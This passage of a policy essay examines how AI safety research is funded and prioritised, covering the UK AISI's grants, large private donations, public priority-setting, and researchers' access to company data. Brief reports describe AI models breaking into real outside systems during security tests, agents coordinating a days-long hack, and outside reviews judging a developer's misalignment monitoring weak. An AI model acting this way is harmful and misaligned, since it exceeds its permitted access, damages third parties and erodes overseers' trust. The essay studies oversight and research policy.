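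Companies can also influence AISI without helping to choose its projects. AISI may want more money from them, and it needs their cooperation for its main job of testing models. AISI's *The Alignment Project* advertises "priority access to top models" to people thinking of working there. A funder in this position has a reason to avoid questions that its partners would resent, even if no company asks it to.

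The Health Effects Institute, which also mixes government and industry money, deals with part of this problem by publishing every result. The Alignment Project made no such promise, and in the August 2025 version of its *Clarification Questions*, AISI said it would decide limits on publication case by case, depending on who was paying. The fund can invest in companies as well as make grants, and researchers backed by investors may have commercial reasons to keep results private. Grants are more likely to lead to open publication, but applicants could not be sure of that in advance.

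Companies are also contributing to a new government laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government is providing £100 million and the two companies are providing up to £200 million in credits and model access instead of cash. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and they encourage researchers to build their work around the donor's products.

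### The second round

When AISI announced the 60 winners in February 2026, it promised that applications for another round would open that summer. By August, the project's website said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to run other academic grant programmes. A later version of AISI's grants page, which the listings site Granted AI reproduces, shows all three programmes closed to applications.

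The UK government promised AISI an extra £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article does not mention grants, so the money may go to AISI's own testing and research.

One cancelled round is a much smaller loss than the halt in AHRQ's grants, because AISI is still paying for projects under way. But AISI had told unsuccessful applicants, including 41 teams that had spent weeks developing full applications, that they could revise their proposals and try again. Researchers who move into a new field for one short grant also need some prospect of another. AISI could cancel the round by changing a notice on a website because it is a directorate of a government department and no law requires it to make grants.

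AISI may have paused its grant programme because private donors greatly increased their spending on the same subject during 2026 and it concluded that its money would do more good elsewhere. If so, it would help researchers to know what AISI plans to fund instead.

### Other public programmes

Britain's largest public programme of AI safety research is probably Safeguarded AI, which is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) rather than AISI. ARIA, a government body that backs ambitious and risky research, is spending £59 million on the programme, which aims to use AI agents to check that critical systems are safe. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists finished and ongoing projects, as well as a cybersecurity track that is open to new applications. Brian Sims reported in Security Matters magazine that a separate Laboratory for AI Security Research started with £8.22 million of government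 money and an invitation to industry to invest.

Canada set up an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The Canadian and Australian institutes contribute to the Alignment Project, but AISI does not say how much.

The US National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of non-medical research, launched a $20 million programme on safe machine learning in 2023. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a private funder now called Coefficient Giving. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of AISI, mainly tests models and develops standards rather than awarding grants.

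### One private grant four times the size

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit then about a month old, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing it needs. Resolution is to pass part of the guaranteed sum on to other alignment researchers.

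Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the wider figures, which cover technical AI safety, security and efforts to bring more people into the field.

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Alignment Project, all backers, first round | £27 million (about $36 million) |
| Extra government money for AISI as a whole, October 2026 | £120 million (about $161 million) |
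| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160 million |
| Coefficient Giving, all of 2024 | $168 million |
| Coefficient Giving, all of 2025 | $351 million |
| Coefficient Giving, August 2026 alone | $352 million |
| Coefficient Giving, all of 2026 (expected) | More than $1 billion |

The grant to Resolution is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project and about equal to AISI's extra £120 million. It took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, while the Alignment Project took more than six months from its launch to its list of winners. Coefficient Giving has reduced the number of people who must agree, so a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

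This speed is valuable if, as Coefficient Giving believes, AI may transform society within a few years. A five-year study like PCORI's would come too late to answer questions about a model that its maker will replace in months. But two people at one foundation cannot consult the way PCORI's board or a priority setting partnership does. Resolution also depends on a single funder so far.

Resolution predicts more private money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. These donors may give generously to alignment research, which could make AI safer and the companies more successful. But they would have less reason to fund a study that might lower the value of the shares their fortunes came from.

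All this weakens the case for another public fund on the same model. In 2025 an alignment researcher turned down by AISI may have had few other sources of funding. Many of the stronger applicants could now find a private donor, so a public grant is less likely to produce research that would not otherwise happen.

### Questions that companies may want to avoid

AI companies invest less in alignment than the public might like, partly because their rivals share the benefit of anything they publish. The insurer in the drug example had the same problem. But the companies would still welcome the answers, since a model that reliably does what people intend is safer to sell. An exception is research showing that current methods cannot work. Resolution says it will look for such obstacles as well as solutions.

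Harm to users is more like the solvent in the exposure example. A company that sells a companion chatbot has little to gain from a study of how several years of use affects people, and could lose a lot.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, tried to measure whether research neglects what happens after companies release their models. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. They used an AI model to classify the papers by title and abstract, and 1,178 were classed as research on safety and reliability.

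The researchers also searched the titles and abstracts of the full collection for words such as "clinician" and "misinformation" that are linked to eight high-risk areas. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they divided each one among institutions according to where its authors worked. The eight areas accounted for only 6 per cent of the universities' papers and 4 per cent of the companies'. The table names the six largest areas, apart from research on disclosure and auditing, and gives the companies' share of each.

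| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI research | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 46% |
| Behaviour, including persuasion, addictive features and flattery | 16 | 6 | 27% |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 24% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15% |
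| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 13% |

The companies' share of research is highest for accuracy, which fits their incentives, because a chatbot that makes things up loses customers. It is lowest for misinformation, which mainly harms people other than the customer. On persuasion and addictive features, their share is close to their share of all research. Universities hardly studied those subjects either, so a lack of corporate interest cannot fully explain the gap in research. Strauss and colleagues attribute part of the gap to researchers' limited access to records of how people use the products, which the companies keep.

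The keyword search was crude. It looked for behaviour using words such as "addictive" and "persuasive", so it could miss a paper about lonely people growing attached to a chatbot if the paper used none of them. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on relationships with chatbots, but a wider search might have found some. The count could also overstate the attention these subjects get. The words for behaviour included "reward-hacking", which means exploiting flaws in how a model's trainers score it. Papers on that often have nothing to do with users. Only 26 per cent of the medical papers and 18 per cent of the finance papers were about safety, and many of the rest may only have described uses for AI.

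The sample leaves out most of the world's universities, including many of the psychologists and doctors who might study users, and anything that companies investigated but did not publish. The researchers work for the AI Disclosures Project and mainly recommend that companies disclose more. Their figures are reasonable evidence that, before the spring of 2025, a few influential institutions published little on harms that occur after release. The figures cannot show how much research there should have been, and they are too old to cover most of AISI's grants.

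### What AISI's grants leave out

AISI picked three projects to show the range of the Alignment Project. LawZero is designing an AI system that judges how reliable information is. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems. Two Stanford researchers are trying to make AI training more predictable. The economists' project comes closest to the concerns of Strauss and colleagues, because it covers how a system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time. But AISI describes it as modelling the problem, not measuring effects on people who already use AI.

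The Systemic Safety Grants come closer to addressing harms after release, since they concern AI in working hospitals and markets. Some Challenge Fund projects could also be unwelcome to a company, for example if they show that its safeguards are easy to defeat. AISI also does research that companies might prefer to avoid, such as its large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, which were published in Science and are featured on its home page. AISI therefore does not ignore users, despite the gap in its grants, but an outside researcher with a different question about users would have had trouble fitting it into the Alignment Project.

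AISI has a strong argument for putting alignment first. Recent events have weakened Strauss and colleagues' complaint that companies interested in dangerous autonomous AI are focusing on speculative future risks. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing in 2026, and Coefficient Giving mentions an investigation of OpenAI agents that coordinated a hack lasting several days. A government with £27 million to spend could reasonably decide that preventing worse incidents mattered more than studying flattery or advertising.

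That argument supports a large total budget for alignment research, whoever provides it. It is less useful for deciding where a government should spend its next few million pounds, now that one private donor expects to commit more than $1 billion in a year to AI safety and related work. A study of chatbots' effects on teenagers might cost little by comparison and have no other funder.

Such a study would also need more time than these grants allow. AISI recommended four to six months for Alignment Project work that it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the project as a whole. The pesticide study in the Salinas Valley took about seven years to produce its IQ results.

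## Could the people affected by AI help choose what is researched?

Experts wrote nearly all the other main lists of priorities for AI safety research, so the teacher who wonders what chatbots do to pupils would have no more luck with those. Companies and non-profits have asked the public how AI systems should behave, but rarely what researchers should find out. Mental health patients and the Dutch public have shown that non-specialists can supply plenty of research questions, though getting clear answers to them has been harder.

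### How experts set the priorities

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a committee of eight had already prepared a draft. The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 33 governments, and on existing research agendas, including those of AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the final version included only points of broad agreement. It sorts technical research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It does not rank these areas, and it leaves out research on policy.

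The participants came from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society, but the civil society groups were mostly specialists in AI. A draft built from existing agendas tends to repeat the gaps in those agendas, and seeking broad agreement lets companies object to questions they dislike. The document also highlights "areas of mutual interest", where competing companies and countries would all gain from sharing research. These areas are worth finding, but they are the opposite of the solvent example, in which the maker was better off not knowing.

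*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) tried to rank research areas. The project came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, which invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers in each area. Of these, 53 took part. They rated areas in the fields they knew, from a list of 105, for importance and tractability on a scale of 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The survey multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a score out of 25.

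| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
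| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The exact order means little, because the top area would have dropped to third if one of the three people who gave it a 5 for importance had given it a 4. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. The general preference for practical testing over theory is more believable, because it appears across many areas and raters.

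Experts can spot research that companies have reason to avoid. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may want to satisfy regulators by understating what its model can do, so companies may invest too little in detecting hidden abilities. That area ranked near the top and had 16 raters, more than any other.

But the survey could not have picked up the teacher's question, because it deliberately left out research on governance and social factors. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84 per cent were specialists in machine learning or computer science. The definition of severe harm also makes disasters more likely to count than slow, widespread effects. If chatbots made a million teenagers lonelier, someone would have to value the harm at $10,000 per teenager for it to reach $10 billion.

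The Singapore group has since moved closer to the teacher's concerns. It met again in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fourth area, society's resilience to failures and misuse, and lists priorities for mental health and consumer protection. These include measuring how often models reinforce users' harmful beliefs, and studying mental health effects in real-world trials that start small and expand cautiously, as drug trials do.

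The experts therefore took up this subject without a formal public consultation, but only after chatbots had been involved in suicides. Users had noticed part of the problem earlier. The same document cites an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press covered the subject. A funder collecting users' questions might have started a study in those months.

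### What the public has been asked

In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI". The teams tested ways for the public to decide what rules AI systems should follow, such as when a chatbot should criticise public figures. The results could guide a company's choices about its product, but they did not set a research agenda.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, has mostly asked similar questions. In 2023 it worked with Anthropic to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. In its later Global Dialogues, it asks people in dozens of countries how they use AI, what they expect from it and what they would accept. The project that came closest to setting research priorities was also in 2023, when it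 worked with OpenAI to have about 1,000 Americans rank their concerns about making AI safe. Such a ranking could help a funder choose subjects, but someone would still have to turn each concern into a question a study can answer.

Most consultations about AI in health care also concern its use. The European Patients' Forum's *AI Survey Report 2026* (2026) drew 874 responses and found that patients were hopeful about AI but wanted stronger safeguards and more involvement. Digital Health's *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) reports a survey by the Patients Association, a British charity, in which only 10 per cent of patients said anyone had told them about the use of AI in their care. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* reports on focus groups in which 17 members of the public discussed the benefits and problems of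 medical AI and how to involve people in such projects.

Exercises to set research or development priorities for medical AI have tended to consult professionals. In *Research priorities for data science and artificial intelligence in global health*, Sheikh, Ozoh and colleagues had 51 experts score 155 research ideas, and predicting outbreaks came near the top. UCLPartners, a British health innovation organisation, is asking anaesthetists which problems in their work AI could help solve. Both exercises focus more on AI's medical uses than on how it might harm patients.

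| Exercise | Who answered | Did it ask for research priorities? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore meetings, 2025 and 2026 | AI researchers, companies, officials and specialist non-profits | Yes |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 technical experts | Yes |
| OpenAI's grants | Members of the public | No, mainly rules for AI systems |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Members of the public | Mostly no, though one project ranked concerns |
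| European Patients' Forum | Patients and others | No, views on AI in care |
| Sheikh and colleagues | 51 experts | Yes, on uses of AI in health |

### Patients' questions about digital mental health

The closest precedent for asking the people affected is a James Lind Alliance partnership on digital technology in mental health care. Hollis, Sampson and colleagues describe it in *Identifying research priorities for digital technology in mental healthcare*. MindTech, a research centre funded by the NIHR, proposed the partnership in 2016 because researchers, technology developers and policymakers had set the agenda with little input from patients.

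The partnership kept developers and people with commercial interests off its steering group, although one person who contributed at the group's meetings ran a digital mental health platform. Mental health charities and researchers who were not clinicians could join the discussions, but every decision needed at least two people with experience of mental illness or caring and at least two health or social care practitioners.

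A survey, five workshops and an online chat drew 644 people. Their suggestions, along with some gaps taken from treatment guidelines, produced 1,529 questions. Merging and filtering reduced these to 137, of which existing reviews had answered only three. In a second round, 628 people chose their favourites from the remaining 134. That was too many to read carefully, so each online participant saw a random 45. Finally, 27 people met at a workshop to choose ten from a shortlist of 26.

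Their first choice was a question about the benefits and risks of replacing face-to-face care with technology, including the effects of losing human contact. It had also come first in the second survey. Other questions were about how to evaluate mental health apps and whether social media can reduce isolation. All were sensible in 2018, and the first matters even more now that a chatbot can imitate a therapist.

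But the scope would have excluded much of what worries the teacher. To keep the project manageable, the partnership considered only technology used to try to improve someone's mental health. It would have accepted a question about a depressed teenager who turned to a chatbot for support, but not one about a healthy teenager who used one for fun and became dependent.

Research that the list clearly produced is hard to find. When the top ten came out, the NIHR was due to turn it into calls for proposals, and Hollis and colleagues planned to track the results. MindTech has since said that the list informed recent NIHR calls, but that the questions remain largely unanswered. An NIHR-funded project described by the University of Sheffield uses health service records to compare digital and talking therapies for anxiety and depression, which is close to the partnership's first question. But the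 government had already put £67 million into digital tools for its talking therapy service, so it had good reason to want the comparison even without the list.

### Eleven thousand questions from the Dutch public

The Netherlands used a much broader approach in 2015, when the government invited anyone to submit a question for science on any subject. According to Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, the consultation was open to researchers, policymakers and businesses as well as the general public, and the questions ranged from social policy to whether the universe is a computer.

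A government letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch official gazette, says that the final agenda grouped the 11,700 original questions into 140. Juries of eminent scientists helped with the grouping, which won support from other researchers but gave experts considerable control over the result. Each final question represents about 84 of the originals on average, compared with 14 in the cystic fibrosis partnership. One covers the influence of new technologies such as robots on people and society. Almost any study of AI could fit under it, including one that nobody in the public had asked for.

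Unlike most partnerships, the Dutch agenda eventually got a large budget of its own. The organisers linked the 140 questions through 25 broad "routes", and in 2018 the government gave the national research council, NWO, the job of carrying out the agenda. Research Professional News' *The Dutch Research Agenda incorporates thousands of questions submitted by the public* reports a budget of €130 million a year, which NWO uses to fund teams of researchers and their partners outside universities. The funding was clearly tied to the agenda, but the agenda was so broad that it is hard to tell which studies would not have happened without it.

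Some academics disliked the idea in principle. Claassen and Düwell mention the usual objection, that shared priorities reduce individual researchers' freedom, in *A National Research Agenda and the Self-understanding of Modern Universities*. Universities and other institutions also feared losing money to one another. A funder can limit both problems by reserving only part of its budget for the public's questions and leaving the rest open to researchers' own ideas.

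### An example: a partnership on companion chatbots

Suppose a mental health charity sets up a partnership on companion chatbots, which companies design to act as a friend or romantic partner. (This example and its figures are invented.) The steering group has 12 members: four current users, two former users, two parents, a GP, a psychiatrist, a school counsellor and a youth worker. The users should include some who like their chatbots, because a group made up only of people who had been harmed might never ask whether the products relieve loneliness.

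Teenagers can take part too. *Defining research priorities for youth public mental health* describes an earlier study in which the McPin Foundation, a mental health research charity, used the Alliance's method to set priorities for research on young people's mental health.

The partnership takes no money from chatbot companies and excludes their staff and investors from the steering group and the vote. The Alliance usually also excludes researchers who are not clinicians, patients or carers, according to *Ethics and health research priority setting*. In this partnership, researchers may advise but not vote, as in the digital mental health partnership. Company engineers can answer factual questions in writing, and the partnership publishes their replies. Therapists may also have a conflict of interest, because a chatbot may compete with them for clients. This is one reason to include a school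 counsellor and a youth worker.

The organisers survey users, families and practitioners, and run sessions in schools and youth clubs. They also look for recurring worries in public forums, where the early signs of dependence appeared. About 1,000 people send in 2,400 questions, which the organisers merge into 80.

The organisers then check whether anyone has already answered these questions. The early partnerships accepted reviews from the past three years, but even a review that recent might cover only chatbots that no longer exist. So the organisers also ask whether the answer is likely to depend on chatbot features that have changed. A finding about how teenagers sleep after late-night conversations may hold for several generations of chatbot, while a finding about how often one model gives dangerous advice may apply only to that model.

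One parent writes, "Is it bad for my daughter to talk to it every night?" The question reaches the final ten, and the funder works with the steering group to make it precise enough to study:

*Among 13- to 17-year-olds who use a companion chatbot most days, does a limit of 30 minutes a day reduce severe loneliness after one year, compared with no limit?*

Families can set the limit with the phone's own controls, so the researchers do not need the company's permission. If 20 per cent of the teenagers without a limit are severely lonely after a year, and the limit reduces this to 15 per cent, the trial needs about 900 teenagers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Because a quarter may drop out, the researchers must recruit 2,400 in total.

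The trial would not fully answer the parent's question, because it tests a limit and not the chatbot itself. The limit might also turn out to make some teenagers lonelier. But the trial would give families something they could act on, and it is more specific than a general call for trials of mental health effects. Only about one in six partnership questions leads to funded research, so the charity should find a funder willing to reserve money for the list before sending out the first survey.

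### Objections

Public participation is most useful for research on how AI affects people, and least useful for research on how the systems work internally. Users and families know which effects matter to them, and researchers can check whether a question is answerable. The parent in the example doesn't need to know how a language model works or how to design a trial. Experts could still object that most people don't know enough about AI to choose research questions, which is a good argument against letting the public set the whole agenda. Few people would think to propose research on predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow, and a workshop would be a poor place to judge whether a mathematical approach to alignment is promising.

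Participatory priority-setting is harder for harms that nobody has suffered yet. An epidemic started with AI's help has no patients to consult until it happens. People tend to ask about what they have experienced, so a list drawn from current users would probably neglect the biological and cyber risks near the top of O'Brien and colleagues' ranking. A partnership could invite the people who would have to respond, such as nurses, emergency planners and the engineers who run water systems, but they too may have little idea of what future models could do. Expert lists are a better guide to these risks, and a funder could budget for them separately from harms people have already experienced.

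People harmed by AI may also not use it themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. It also puts the number of people who do not use generative AI at 6.8 billion. A survey advertised inside chatbot apps would miss nearly all of these non-users.

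Organised groups may dominate an open call for questions. A company could urge loyal users to ask about the benefits of its product, and a campaign group could submit large numbers of questions about the product's dangers. The Dutch exercise accepted questions from businesses, and *From Vision for Science to Dutch National Research Agenda in 365 days*, the organisers' account, lists organisations that helped people write their questions. Such help is useful to someone who has never written a research question, but it also lets the helper influence what that person asks.

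Merging identical questions removes some of the advantage a group gains by submitting the same question hundreds of times. At the voting stage, the Alliance gives the votes of patients and carers the same total weight as those of clinicians, so neither side can win by turning out more voters. The chatbot partnership could add a randomly selected panel, and it should require user groups to declare any company funding. These measures would not completely stop a determined lobby. But existing expert exercises have a similar weakness, since AI companies help write the Singapore priorities and O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited researchers to rate the fields they work in.

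The list may also be out of date before anyone funds it. The digital mental health partnership took about two years from proposal to top ten, and MindTech concedes that the list predates much of today's AI technology. If a funder took a year to choose a team and the study took five, the results would come about eight years after the proposal. The Singapore group updated its priorities in about a year, but working that quickly is easier when the participants are already experts and there aren't thousands of replies to sort.

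Some of the delay is avoidable. AI tools can help sort and merge questions, as long as people check that unusual ones aren't lost. If a funder has set money aside, it can start writing its call for proposals while the final vote is under way. The partnership can also repeat a short survey every year instead of starting again after a decade, as the children's emergency doctors did. The choice of questions matters too, because one about a particular chatbot may be out of date within months, while the one patients put first in 2018, about what people lose when technology replaces human contact, would still be worth a trial today.

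## What would a public funder of AI research need besides grants?

The hypothetical trial of a daily limit on companion chatbots would need no company's permission, but few studies of AI are so easy to arrange. The company usually controls the model, the records of how people use it, and the terms on which anyone may test it. A public funder would therefore need a way to get access as well as money. It would also need results soon enough to be useful, and an income that people offended by its findings could not easily cut off. A small levy on AI companies could raise enough money. Access looks harder, because Europe's new legal right to companies' internal data had produced no approved requests by September 2026.

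### What a grant cannot buy

Suppose the trial shows that the limit reduces loneliness, and a psychologist wins £500,000 to find out why. She suspects that some chatbots keep teenagers talking by sounding hurt when they try to leave. To test this, she would want to read real conversations, which are stored by the company that runs the chatbot. She would also want two versions of the chatbot that differ only in how they respond to a goodbye, and only the company can make those. If she opened fake accounts to provoke the behaviour, the company could close them for breaking its terms of service.

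Users can partly solve this by downloading and donating their own conversations. But volunteers may differ from other users and may hold back the conversations that matter most.

Social media researchers have lost access to data they once had. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, writes that Twitter, now X, withdrew free research access in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year. Meta has since agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits for American teenagers and restrictions on late-night use. Boutopoulou, who works for a publicly funded British taskforce on data access, asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. Researchers with access to Meta's own records could probably find out much of this without a new trial.

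### Protecting people who test AI systems

Outside researchers often look for flaws in an AI system by trying to make it misbehave, which is called red teaming. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, write that leading companies' terms of service forbid much of this work. The terms are meant to stop criminals, but they also let a company close a researcher's account or sue. They report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often, and repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system plagiarised images.

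Longpre and colleagues also report, based on informal discussions with others in the field, that some researchers chose tamer tests to stay out of trouble and some shared their findings only with friends. The evidence is anecdotal and comes from people who wanted stronger protection. It also leaves out anyone the rules deterred from doing such research at all, so it could understate the problem.

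The paper proposes that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith, obey the law and follow set rules, such as reporting a flaw promptly and usually keeping the details confidential for about 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close those researchers' accounts, or would at least offer them a fair appeal.

The legal promise would do little to protect criminals who claim to be researchers, because it covers only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules. Deciding who may keep an account is harder, because a company has to do so before it knows how people will behave. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's user data.

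OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of a paper by Longpre and colleagues, though they found its scope unclear. Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for traditional security research, but they alone decided who was acting in good faith. A funder could not rely on these promises because companies can withdraw them. Governments could require stronger safe harbours from companies whose AI they buy. Even then, the psychologist's fake accounts would be protected, but she would still have no real conversations to study.

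### What an invited evaluator gets to see

Some companies have instead given deeper access to evaluators they choose. In the best-documented case, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has worked on Anthropic's reports about the risks of its own systems.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests, so an outsider does not always depend entirely on what a company discloses.

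Its next review depended much more on disclosure. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal report of August 2026. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

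Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review and did neither, but it did redact a later one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers unable to check METR's judgement.

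The details matter because public and private accounts can differ. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

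Preparing records for an outsider can also improve a company's own work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of its models breaking into real outside systems during security tests. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

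Akinai (2026), writing in Japanese for Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that since 15 October six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The first complaint is more serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR's criticisms suggest that it has stayed independent so far, but its reviews concern catastrophic risks, and a psychologist studying lonely teenagers has not been offered similar access.

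### Europe's right to company data

The European Union has tried to give researchers a legal right to platform data, so that they don't have to depend on invitations from companies. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about 10 per cent of its population. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes two routes to the data. One covers public data, such as posts. The other lets approved researchers request internal records, such as logs of what people saw and decisions about which posts to remove.

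To use the second route, researchers must belong to a research institution, protect personal data, study a "systemic risk" and publish their results free of charge, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025). They apply to a national regulator rather than the company. Ireland's regulator handles most requests because most of the companies have their European headquarters there.

This route opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission. They had approved none by September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, that Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Regulators often send applications back several times, and a study of three platforms needs three applications.

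DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) recounts one team's request for TikTok data. The Irish regulator took about 80 working days to reply and rejected the request on five of seven grounds. For example, the researchers had not shown that they were independent of commercial interests or that they could keep the data secure. These conditions are fair when the data may reveal what millions of people watched, but few university teams can meet them without a lawyer and a secure computing facility. A funder could pay for both.

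The public route has produced a clearer result. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* lists the obstacles as slow reviews, tight quotas and restrictive rules on who could apply. The decision also established that platforms may not use their contracts to ban scraping, the automated collection of public pages. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). The route had been in force since 2023, so researchers waited nearly three years for that plan.

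The EU's Digital Services Act may soon help people who study chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Act, which gives newly designated services four months to comply (European Commission, *Gesetz über digitale Dienste*, 2026). But the Act has no category for AI systems, and ChatGPT qualifies because it can search the web. OpenAI could therefore argue that a private conversation about loneliness isn't a search. The Act also doesn't define "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to offer only anonymous, ready-made statistics. A companion app with five million European users would be too small for these duties to apply.

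### Public computers

Governments can also lend researchers computing power. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) shares equipment, data and credits from AI companies with academics and non-profits. Shared computing power is most useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers can keep a copy, change it and test it for years, and no company can close their account. With this computing power, the psychologist could build her two versions of a chatbot.

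But she could not be sure the result applied to the commercial products teenagers use. Credits for a company's own model let her test the real product, but only on the company's terms. Longpre and colleagues propose that NAIRR also help choose the bodies that approve researchers' accounts, and perhaps review appeals when a company suspends one. NAIRR, a public computing scheme, would then also have some influence over which researchers get access to companies' models.

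### Studies that outlast the model

PCORI's studies take about five years on average. If a company replaces its main model every four months, it will go through 15 models in that time. Even without a five-year trial, METR did not publish its findings about Anthropic's July models until November.

A long trial can still give a fair comparison despite these changes if researchers assign the treatment at random. In a trial of daily limits for teenagers, an update changes the chatbot both for those with a limit and for those without one. The measured effect is then an average over several versions of the chatbot. Researchers can record the date of each update and check whether the effect changed afterwards, though each period will contain less data.

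How long an answer stays useful depends mostly on whether the question is about people or about one version of a product.

| Question | How long the answer may last | Suitable funding |
|---|---|---|
| Does a daily limit reduce loneliness in teenagers? | Several years | A long trial |
| Does a training method reduce deception? | Several years, if it works on models from different companies | A grant that includes retests on new models |
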